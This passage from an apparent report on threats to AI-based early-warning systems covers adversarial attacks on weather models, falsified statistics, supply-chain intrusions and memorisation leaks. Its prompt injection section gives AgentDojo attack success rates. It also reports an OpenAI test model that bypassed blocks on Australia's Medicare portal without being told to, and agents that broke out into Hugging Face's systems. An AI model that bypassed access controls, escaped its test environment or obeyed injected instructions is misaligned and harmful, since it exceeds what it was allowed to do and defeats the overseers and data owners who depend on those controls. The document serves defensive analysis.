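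The researchers used the same method to alter forecasts of real disasters. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020, they altered the grids from two and a half days before its peak. GenCast then forecast no rain over the target area, and the storm appeared to rain itself out over the sea. For the European heatwave of 2006, the method overshot and produced temperatures of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question in midsummer. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast, which moved the predicted path from New Orleans to that point.

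It would have been easier to falsify the forecast of where Hurricane Katrina would come ashore than to hide the storm from forecasters, who could see it plainly on satellite pictures. Officials need that forecast to decide which city to evacuate.

### What the attacker would need

The researchers had GenCast's weights, the numbers that define the model, so they could calculate how a small change in any input would affect the forecast. An attacker without the weights would have to experiment on the live system. At one forecast every 12 hours, even a thousand trials, which is few for such an attack, would take 500 days. The developers of many models publish the weights, however, so attackers would not need to run these trials.

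A real attacker would also have to falsify the data repeatedly, because forecasts are updated every few hours from fresh readings and one false grid would corrupt only one forecast. With updates every 12 hours, someone trying to hide a storm two days away would need to corrupt several forecasts in a row, until it was too late for officials to act.

The largest gap between the experiment and a real attack is the merging step. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, whereas a hostile satellite operator could alter only that satellite's readings before they are merged. Merging compares those readings with others and with the previous forecast, rejects some and dilutes the rest, so the exact pattern that fools the model might not survive. The researchers respond that their limit on the noise already allows for how little one satellite can contribute, and that merging carries old information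 forward, so an attacker could spread smaller changes over many days. Both points are reasonable, but the attack would still need to be tested with false readings.

No published study appears to have run that test. Later work has extended the attack in other directions:

- Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, another AI weather model. Random noise had barely changed its forecasts in earlier tests, but carefully chosen changes did, even when the researchers altered only temperature or only South America. The pattern of the changes therefore matters more than their size.
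- Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, steered forecasts at chosen places while keeping the altered input close to the original.
- Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, redirected the predicted path of Hurricane Maria. They had full access to the weather model, GraphCast, but not to the software that picks out storm tracks, so they trained a stand-in that imitated it. Most of their method alters the model's forecast before the tracking software reads it, which a real attacker could do only by breaking into a computer.

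All three teams started from finished grids or forecasts, so the question of the merging step remains open.

Researchers also disagree about whether the false weather looks real. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran an adapted version of the attack on 219 extreme rainfall events. In several cases the rain vanished with no extra rain nearby, which they call unrealistic, whereas Imgrund and colleagues had found a storm that died out believably. One possible reason is that the rerun altered the weather only 12 hours before the rain, leaving little time for a storm to fade. Ueyama and colleagues were also promoting their own rival method, which finds real changes to the atmosphere that would reduce rain.

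### Weather services that use AI models

ECMWF put its first AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, and in June added a version that runs many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2026). The products are available to the weather services of ECMWF's 35 member and cooperating states. The American weather agency NOAA launched its own set of AI models in December 2025 (Ocean News, *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*). Germany's weather service has AICON, which a title listed in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026) calls operational.

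Anyone can download the weights of ECMWF's operational models, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the model. But GenCast and AIFS are different models, and nobody appears to have published the same attack on AIFS. In May 2026 ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of four outside models, including GraphCast and FourCastNet.

An accidental fault has shown that a change to the merged grid can produce false forecasts in an operational system. AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain, which ECMWF's staff nicknamed "Rain Pox", far from any real weather system. An update to the physics-based system had changed the soil moisture in the starting grid, and AIFS had learned a link between soil moisture and rain that does not exist in nature. The staff corrected the soil data and retrained the model.

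Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic knew of no such attack outside research when they wrote *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (2026), a white paper for ECMWF. They judged that the same attack on a physics-based model would take too much time and money to be practical, because nobody can easily calculate how the model's forecast responds to each input. This gives weather services a good reason to keep physics-based models running alongside AI ones.

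The merging step may not protect AI models for much longer. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that most of these models still start from a merged grid, but that newer systems such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather learn to forecast directly from observations. An attacker with the weights of such a system could calculate which individual readings to change.

### Governments that falsify their own figures

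A government can mislead foreign forecasters about its own country by falsifying the official figures it publishes. Its motive is usually domestic, such as winning an election or paying less to creditors, and the harm to a foreign ministry's forecast is a side effect.

Argentina is one of the best-documented cases. In January 2007 the government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index, and reported inflation then stayed far below the rise in shop prices. The economist Alberto Cavallo wrote software that collected prices every day from supermarket websites. From late 2007 to early 2011 these prices rose by about 20% a year, while the official inflation rate was about 8%. The same method gave results close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile and Colombia, so the gap came from Argentina's statistics rather than from the use of online prices. The government fined private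 economists who published higher estimates. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, the first time it had done so to any country.

Suppose a model uses the buying power of wages to forecast unrest, and wages rise by 15% a year. If official figures put inflation at 8% when it is really 20%, buying power appears to grow by 6.5% a year (1.15/1.08) but actually falls by about 4% (1.15/1.20). The model's forecast of unrest would probably be too low.

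Falsified official figures are likely to damage conflict forecasts less than forecasts of debt crises, hunger or disease. Conflict models rely mainly on data about past violence, so a false inflation figure would have little effect on a system such as CAST, though a government that hid the fighting itself would affect it greatly.

Night-time satellite images offer a rough check on reported economic growth, because richer places usually give off more light. The economist Luis Martínez compared many countries and found that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so an economy that actually grew by 4% might report 5.4%. The method compares groups of countries and cannot prove that one country's figure for one year is false. Light data also leave out much of farming,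 and light levels change when a city replaces its street lamps or loses power.

### Outbreaks that governments do not report

A government that reports an outbreak promptly can expect to lose trade and tourism, which gives governments a reason to hide outbreaks. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region.

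China's handling of SARS, a new and often deadly lung disease, shows how damaging delay can be. The first known cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. On 10 February 2003 someone asked on ProMED, an email network for disease reports, about rumours of deaths there, and the next day China told the World Health Organization of 305 cases. In early April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to journalists that a single hospital in the city was treating about 60. On 20 April the government raised its count for Beijing from 37 to 339 and removed the minister and the mayor.

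How long an undercount delays a warning depends on how fast the disease spreads. The April correction raised the count about ninefold. If cases had been doubling every week, a system set to warn at a fixed number of cases would have warned more than three weeks late (2^3.2 ≈ 9.2). A system that tracked the growth rate would have done better as long as officials hid a constant share of cases, because reported cases would have grown at the same rate as actual cases. But when the government corrected its figures, that system would have shown a ninefold jump in cases.

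The World Health Organization's members responded in 2005 with new International Health Regulations, which require a government to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The rules also let the organisation ask governments about reports from unofficial sources, but they do little to remove a government's incentive to stay quiet.

Sewage can reveal infections that no doctor has reported, because infected people shed the virus whether or not they have seen a doctor. British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022 although nobody in the city had been diagnosed with paralysis. A government usually cannot sample another country's sewers without permission, but it can test passengers arriving from that country or the waste tanks of their aircraft. In late December 2022, as China was lifting its Covid restrictions, it stopped publishing daily case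 counts. Almost half the passengers on two flights from China to Milan then tested positive.

The usefulness of sampling one aircraft depends on how common the infection is. If 1% of travellers carry it, a flight of 200 people has an 87% chance of carrying at least one infected passenger (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is only 18%, and the health service would need to sample several flights. Sampling can show that a disease is present and identify the variant. It gives a poor estimate of the number of cases in the travellers' home country, because air travellers are not typical of the population and some never use the aircraft's toilets.

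### Decoys and concealment

A government under observation can change what satellites photograph, although the images seem harder to falsify than statistics because the government does not take them. Armies used dummy tanks in the Second World War, and in 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. In an early-warning system, decoys tend to cause false alarms and concealment tends to cause missed warnings.

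India hid the preparations for its May 1998 nuclear tests from satellites, and the tests took American intelligence by surprise. In 1995 American satellites had photographed preparations at the Pokhran test site, and the American ambassador showed pictures to Indian officials to persuade them to stop. The officials learned from this what had given them away. In 1998 the engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back in its usual place before satellites passed overhead.

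Automation makes this kind of concealment harder in some ways. Software can examine every image of every site on the day it arrives, while a human team must choose a few. There are also far more satellites than in 1998, some with radar that works at night and through cloud, so an engineer at Pokhran today would have much less time between passes.

But software can also fail where a person would not. In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American military's Central Command, later said that many computer vision models had trouble recognising an aircraft covered this way. A trick that fools a model will tend to work on every image the model examines until somebody notices and retrains it. An army can also test such tricks in private by photographing its own equipment and running published models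 on the pictures.

Real troop movements can also mislead a system that looks for unusual activity. In the months before the October War of 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed forces for exercises. Israel called up reservists in May against an attack that did not come, and in October many of its intelligence officers mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

Repeated military exercises can also mislead a program that learns what is normal from past images. Suppose it counts an average of 100 vehicles near a border each week, with a standard deviation of 20, and sets its alert threshold three standard deviations above the average, at 160. If the neighbouring country then holds a week-long exercise with 250 vehicles every month for a year, and the program includes those weeks in its records, the average rises to about 135 and the standard deviation to about 66, which raises the threshold to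 about 330. The program would flag the early exercises, but by the end of the year 300 vehicles could gather for an invasion without setting off an alert.

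## Cyber intrusion and attacks through suppliers

In the last example, an army needed a year of exercises to raise a program's alert threshold from 160 vehicles to about 330. An intruder with access to the program's settings could enter the new number directly. Similarly, a hostile satellite operator must get false readings past a weather service's quality checks and merging step, but an intruder on the service's own computers could alter the merged grid directly.

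Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, consider cyber intrusions often more practical than mathematical attacks on a model, provided the attacker can get into the network (*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, 2025). They argue that intruders now want more than stolen data or control of a network, and that some will try to slow an AI system down, make it less accurate, or flood its users with false alarms.

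### What an intruder can reach

| Target | What an intruder gains | Would officials notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | False calm or false violence in the newest records | Rarely, because suppliers often revise recent records |
| Stored data | A lasting change in what the model learns from | Only by comparing it with an older copy |
| Model file | Control of the forecasts, or a copy to practise on | A replacement, if somebody checks the file; a theft, probably not |
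| Threshold and settings | Control over which forecasts become alerts | Only by rereading the settings |
| Dashboard | Control over what the analyst sees | When somebody compares the screen with the database |
| Alert channel | Silence, or an alert that nobody ordered | At the next test or real alert |

Late reporting makes tampering with a data feed harder to detect. The number of ACLED records for Africa covering one week in June 2024 nearly doubled over the following six months, so a download with a dozen battles missing would look like an ordinary delay. A ministry could compare its copy with an ally's, but this would not reveal tampering at the supplier, because both copies would contain the same altered data.

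Changes to stored data last longer. Altering two records in the ministry's file of 300 past crises was enough to take the border province below the alert threshold. A backup helps only if it dates from before the change and somebody thinks to compare it with the current file.

Engineers can detect a replaced model file by computing its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Copying the file does not change its checksum, and an intruder with a copy could privately test articles to plant until one brought the forecast below 0.10.

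Altering only the dashboard is riskier for the intruder. The screen might show 0.05 for the border province while the database still holds 0.15. If the automatic alert uses the database, the alert will still reach the analyst looking at the false number.

False messages in the alert channel attract attention quickly. In February 2013 intruders got into emergency-alert equipment at several American television stations, including one in Great Falls, Montana, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. The stations had not changed the factory passwords. Viewers could tell this warning was false, but a false flood warning would have been harder to recognise.

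### A changed threshold and an outage

Suppose the foreign ministry receives 25 alerts a month. Twenty are for districts with forecasts between 0.10 and 0.20, and 3 of these districts turn violent. The other five are for districts with higher forecasts, and 2 of these turn violent. Each response still costs 2 million and avoids a loss of 20 million if violence occurs. An intruder then raises the alert threshold from 0.10 to 0.20.

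| | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 25 | 5 |
| True alerts | 5 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 20% | 40% |
| Cost of responses | 50 million | 10 million |
| Loss avoided | 100 million | 40 million |
| Balance | +50 million | +30 million |

The ministry is 20 million a month worse off, yet its usual checks would look normal or better. The Brier score is unchanged because the forecasts are unchanged. A larger share of the alerts is true, and analysts have fewer to investigate. The three missed districts look like the misses any system makes. If nobody reviews the settings for a year, the loss comes to 240 million.

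A week without any alerts would cost about 12.5 million, a quarter of the monthly 50 million, and probably less, because analysts could see that the system was down and would telephone embassies instead.

This comparison assumes the outage falls in an ordinary week. In a region with two new wars a year, a one-week outage at a random time has about a 4% chance (2/52) of covering the week before one of them. A state planning an offensive can time the outage for that week. Analysts would also be busiest then, and some embassies they normally call might have closed.

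An outage is also a poor warning of war. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dealt with 80 nationally significant cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, about three every two weeks. A ministry that treated each one as a sign of war would raise frequent false alarms.

### Two real outages

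An attack in November 2025 on CodeRED, a commercial warning service, stopped many American local governments from sending residents emergency alerts about floods, fires and gas leaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System*, a criminal group called INC Ransom said it entered the supplier's systems on 1 November and encrypted the files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed. BeyondMachines' *Nationwide CodeRED emergency alert system Compromised by ransomware gang* reports that police in Great Falls discovered the outage that day while preparing a scheduled test.

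Precautions then spread the damage. The supplier suspended access to CodeRED, and the federal alert system began disconnecting every authority that used CodeRED to write its alerts, according to City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025). Fort Worth could still send alerts by a backup route, but SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US* reports that other places could not.

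Local governments in 15 states issued notices about the attack. Morton County (2025), in North Dakota, warned residents that the intruders might have their names, addresses, phone numbers and CodeRED passwords. The supplier abandoned the old platform and built a new one from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so some newer accounts were missing. A resident who had signed up that summer might have missed a flood warning even after the service seemed to be working again.

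CodeRED delivers warnings that officials have already decided to send, so the attack affected the last step of the warning process, not the forecasts. Ministries can learn from this that hundreds of authorities can depend entirely on one supplier to deliver their alerts.

The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a looser analogy, because the affected services handle benefits and pensions, not forecasts. The department detected an attempt at unauthorised access on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took a range of online services down as a precaution. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Universal Credit online platform came back the following Wednesday. The state pension and child maintenance platforms returned a week after the attack, according to LBC's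 *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept making about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, while some of its online services were disrupted, and it found no evidence that it had lost customers' data. The department's *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* says that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk for customers. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office saw no evidence of attacks on other departments.

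Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or the attackers, and Burnham's assessment is not a completed forensic finding, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Burnham ordered an expert review at the department and a rapid assessment of defences across government.

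In both cases, defenders shut down services themselves because they could not tell how far the intruder had got. An attacker who wants a warning system offline for a particular week may therefore only need to break in and be detected.

### From an outside component to a forecast

A ministry's forecasting system contains much software that the ministry did not write. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch's test version. The installation program gave priority to the public library, so developers who tried to install the real component got the malicious one. The package sent the attacker usernames, network addresses and files from the user's home folder.

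A similar attack could reach a government forecast in this way:

1. A developer at a forecasting company installs a new version of the toolkit, and the false component comes with it.
2. The component copies the developer's files, including a login key for the server that holds the company's models.
3. The intruder uses the key to replace one model with another that gives lower probabilities for a single country.
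4. The company sends the model to the ministry in its next routine update.
5. The forecast for the border province falls from 0.15 to 0.05, and no alert goes out.

The first two steps follow the 2022 attack, and the others are hypothetical. In that attack, the false component also copied the folder where users keep such login keys, according to the notice PyTorch's developers published that December. The ministry's own computers never ran the false component, so a search of them would find nothing. The update did come from the company, so it would also pass a check of its origin. The ministry could catch the change by running the same set of old questions through each new version and comparing the answers, as long as the set included the affected country.

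Model files can carry malicious code, because some common formats allow a file to run code when somebody opens it. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing AI models, and were still finding some a year later. One popular toolkit now has a safe mode, but it still loads old files by the old, vulnerable method. A ministry that keeps a model for a decade so that its forecasts stay comparable may have such files.

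Hugging Face, which hosts the models, is another target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Compressing a model, which agencies do to run it on cheaper computers, can also activate hidden behaviour. In experiments that Smith and Ingram review, researchers made models whose altered behaviour appeared only after compression. An agency that tests only the full model could therefore miss hidden behaviour in the compressed version it runs.

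A flaw in a shared component can disrupt services even without an attack. In October 2026 researchers used AI to find critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Australia took several government sites offline to fix the flaws, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A forecasting system that downloads official figures from one of those sites would have received none until the site was back online.

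### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text hidden in a document acts as an instruction to the language model that reads it. It works because a model receives its operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the retrieved web pages as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to treat these parts differently, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A planted article can also mislead a forecaster with false facts alone, without any hidden instructions. Zhang and Stadie put no hidden instructions in their fabricated reports, so their results measure only the effect of false facts.

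The harm an order can do depends on what the system is allowed to do. Suppose a forecaster for the border province retrieves a web page containing hidden text.

- If the system can only read and answer, the worst result is a wrong forecast.
- If it can also change the event database, it might delete last month's battles, and every later forecast would be too low.
- If it can send messages, it might issue a false alert to the minister's office, or send the analysts' questions to a stranger.

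The analyst might see nothing unusual in any of these cases, because the system would be using its own legitimate access. Security software that looks for stolen passwords or strange logins would not find any.

Smith and Ingram cite two published flaws of this general kind. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, could have caused it to send out private data because of a document it consulted. A component of LangChain, a toolkit that connects language models to other software, was meant to do arithmetic but allowed an attacker to run any code. Neither flaw is evidence of an attack on a government. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting all automation in systems that can act without a person's approval.

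AgentDojo, a test that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, measured how often such instructions work. It gave AI assistants ordinary tasks, such as managing email or a bank account, and hid hostile instructions in the data they read. Against the best-performing models, the instructions worked in fewer than 25% of cases, and in about 8% when a separate detector screened the data. Those models are two years old, so rates for current models will differ.

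Even a low success rate is worrying when attempts are easy to repeat. If each hidden instruction had an 8% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who placed 20 of them would have an 81% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92²⁰). Instructions with similar wording tend to fail together, so the real chance would be lower. But a forecaster that reads hundreds of pages a day gives an attacker many opportunities. No government appears to have published such a test of its own warning system.

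### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a government website during testing, without being told to. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the model's task as research on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked some of the model's requests, the model bypassed the blocks.

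PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, from the Australian prime minister's department, calls this "mis-aligned activity" during an internet research task. The government withheld the full report of its review, but it has made these findings public:

- The intrusion took place on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates it to early on 19 June, Australian time.
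- The agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.
- The government believes that the agent saw no personal information.
- Three other government health and crime-statistics sites that the agent visited appear to have received only normal requests for public information.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed a public mailbox at the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber agency the same day. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. The email arrived 12 weeks after the intrusion. A warning system that used the portal's figures every month would have produced about three forecasts in that time.

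The portal publishes statistics, not forecasts, so the incident is only analogous to an attack on a forecasting system. It most resembles an intrusion into a data feed. In its email, OpenAI described the file its model created as a small test file, and nobody has reported altered statistics. But an intruder who can write to a server that publishes official figures may be able to change them, and the agency learned of this intrusion from OpenAI.

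The agent's task was also much like that of a language-model forecaster, which searches the web for a figure and keeps trying until it gets one. A ministry's own forecaster could therefore break into a neighbouring country's statistics office while answering an ordinary question. None of the attackers in a normal threat model would be involved, and the neighbouring country might reasonably take the break-in for espionage.

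On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. They include these measures:

- **AI companies.** Consider requiring them to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time, and explore protection for those that report promptly, including near misses.
- **Criminal law.** Consider penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.
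- **Government agencies.** Clarify when they must report flaws and incidents, improve their response procedures and basic defences, and train staff in AI.
- **Exposed systems.** Reduce the number that the internet can reach, and shut down or separate those that do not need a connection.
- **Expertise.** Work out what the national AI Safety Institute needs for research and testing, and encourage leading AI companies to do safety work in Australia.
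- **Crisis plans.** Consider how AI could affect the hazards that national plans cover, and report by the end of 2026.

The crisis-plan measure comes closest to early warning. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government merely "consider" it. The government says it will introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties.

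CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that officials told departments in September to review the security of outdated systems. The Medicare portal was one of these systems, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer site.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

According to official reports from late 2026, AI has made intrusions quicker and cheaper. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software originally built to test an organisation's defences. It lets an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, study the results and plan the next attempt. They combine it with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. One of these attack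 programs, ARTEX, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission, whose research centre helps identify countries at risk of conflict.

The NCSC holds that these attacks are faster but not new in kind, because it found that they used no novel weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no capability they could not already get. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among the common entry points. Intruders also used default passwords in 2013 to issue a false warning that the dead were rising. The agency's annual report likewise found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in familiar ways, through flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of valid accounts or remote-access services.

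Other official statements put more weight on the change. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber agency, called AI "the defining force" in the past year's threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity, up 80% in a year, though that number also depends on how hard it looked. It also counted the unintended actions of AI agents as a new threat, and the Medicare case supports this. In December the NCSC itself warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

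The two views are compatible, because an old weakness becomes more dangerous when attackers reach it before the defender does. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that Australia's guidance to agencies in May warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks was shrinking from days to hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, gave a much steeper fall, from two and a half years to about 10 hours. Both estimates end in hours, though their starting points must measure different things.

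A ministry that installs fixes 14 days after a flaw becomes known is not exposed if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw. If they need 10 hours, it is exposed for more than 13 of the 14 days. This is why the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months (Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026)).

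Lower costs also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose one attempted break-in in 20 succeeds. If an attempt costs $20,000 in skilled labour, each success costs $400,000 on average, which is a lot to pay to hide a few weeks of fighting in one district. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, a success costs $4,000. An attacker might then target a regional statistics office or a small charity that supplies conflict records, neither of which is likely to have many security staff.

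Australia advised agencies that they do not need the most advanced AI models to protect themselves and should fix neglected basics first. The NCSC gives similar advice for now, but expects AI to eventually be the best defence against these attacks.

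## How these systems leak sensitive information

An early-warning system can leak sensitive information without anyone breaking into it. A commercial provider learns something from every search the system sends it, and anyone who reads a published forecast learns what the ministry has noticed.

The foreign ministry's system might hold several secrets about the border province. A displacement list gives the names and phone numbers of families who fled the fighting over the road. One field report comes from a schoolteacher in a village with a single school, so a reader could identify the teacher even without a name. The analysts' past questions show which militia commanders they are watching, and those commanders would learn from the forecast of 0.15 that somebody has noticed them.

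Aid agencies hold far larger collections. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) reports that the UN refugee agency has registered over 19 million people and holds 15.8 million photographs of faces. The World Food Programme has records on more than 31 million people. Intelligence services could add more. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that warning systems could learn from mobile-phone data and dating apps, which can show where troops are moving. They also describe government models that would learn from secret data on groups and top-secret data on individuals, and expect agencies to pay to keep such models on computers with no outside connection.

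### What a trained model can reveal

Language models are meant to learn general patterns from their training data, but they also store some passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it produces the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). In 2021, researchers recovered hundreds of exact training passages from the outputs of GPT-2, an early language model, including some that were rare and sensitive.

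*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and reports that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages repeated in their training data. Among related languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less text, so a field report in a small local language may be at greater risk than the same report in French.

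Safeguards in commercial products reduce this leakage but don't eliminate it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and recovered varying amounts of text from all four. Popular books are easy to extract because their text appears so often on the web. An agency's report might appear in the training data only once, though developers who train a model further on a small set of documents often go through the set several times.

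Some extraction results may overstate the danger. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will copy text already in its prompt whether or not it saw that text in training. Researchers therefore need to run the same test on similar text the model has never seen. If a model completed 30 of 100 training passages and 25 of 100 new ones, only the five extra completions would be evidence of memorisation.

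Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose a security service has obtained the schoolteacher's report from a seized phone. If it could show that the ministry's model was trained on the report, it would know that the teacher was an informant.

Most attacks that test whether a record was in a model's training data rely on the model predicting that data slightly better than new text. But a formulaic report is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) address this in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* by estimating how much better the model could still become at predicting a record. Little room for improvement suggests that the model was trained on it.

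Membership inference attacks often fail against large models trained on the open web, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Many apparent successes came from comparing training text with text of a different kind. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of documents, makes membership inference much easier because each document has more influence. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, which may reduce memorisation.

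Even against fine-tuned models, the attacks are unreliable. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for twelve attacks. On one dataset, nine scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the other three scored about 0.71 or 0.72. The best attack found 30% of the records in the training data when set to wrongly flag 10% of those outside it, and 5.3% when set to wrongly flag 1%.

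Suppose the security service has seized 1,000 messages, 100 of which had reached the ministry and been used to train its model. At the looser setting, the attack would flag 30 of those 100 and 90 of the others, so a flagged message would have a 25% chance of being one the model learned from, up from 10% before the attack. At the stricter setting, it would flag about 5 of the 100 and 9 of the others, and the chance would be 37%. Neither result would be proof in court, but a service that hunts informants may not wait for proof, and most of the people it arrested would never have written to the ministry.

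### Small models and document searches

A small statistical model stores only a few numbers, so it cannot repeat a report, but it can still reveal a record if it has few to learn from. In the ministry's file of past crises, 3 of the 20 that resembled the present one escalated, which gave a forecast of 0.150. If the ministry adds one secret case and the forecast rises to 0.190 (4/21), anyone who knows the method can tell that the new crisis escalated. A fall to 0.143 (3/21) would show that it did not. With 300 escalations in 2,000 similar cases, adding a case that escalated would raise the forecast only to 0.1504, which rounding would hide. This risk does not apply to a model such as CAST, because ACLED already publishes the records it learns from.

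Systems that search internal documents leak in a simpler way. They put the documents they retrieve into the model's prompt, and capable models copy easily from their prompts, so the system may show any document it finds to whoever asked. A hidden instruction in another document might also make the system send the text to an outsider. Refusals can leak information too. If the system answers "no records found" for most villages but "you do not have access" for one village, the user learns that the ministry has a source there.

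The best protection is to search only the documents the user is allowed to open, and to give the same reply whether a document is missing or forbidden. Document search also makes it easier than fine-tuning does to delete a source's information on request, because staff can remove a report from the collection in a minute, whereas removing its influence from a fine-tuned model usually means retraining it.

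### What the questions give away

An analyst who asks a commercial model about a border province sends the provider the question and perhaps supporting documents. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, counts users' questions and uploads among the data that enter an AI system, which may also log details of each use. The provider's staff, an intruder, or a government with legal power over the provider could read a stored question.

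A language-model forecaster multiplies these traces. If each of the AIA Forecaster's ten agents ran five searches, one question about the militias would leave 50 queries with a search company, many of them naming the road or a commander. A ministry that suddenly goes from asking about the province once a month to asking every hour also reveals its concern, even if nobody reads the queries.

Decoy questions offer only limited cover. Suppose that for every real question, the ministry sends nine about other districts, chosen at random from 200. This costs ten times as much, and in the first week an observer has a 10% chance of picking the right district. But if the ministry asks about the border province again in each of the next two weeks, with fresh decoys each time, there is about a 98% chance that the province will be the only district on all three lists. Keeping the same decoys each week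 would avoid this.

A ministry can avoid sending its questions to outside services by running an open model on its own computers and searching a downloaded copy of the news. Its forecasts might be less accurate, because the strongest models are available only through their makers, and less timely, because the copy would always be a little out of date.

### Files that staff paste or send

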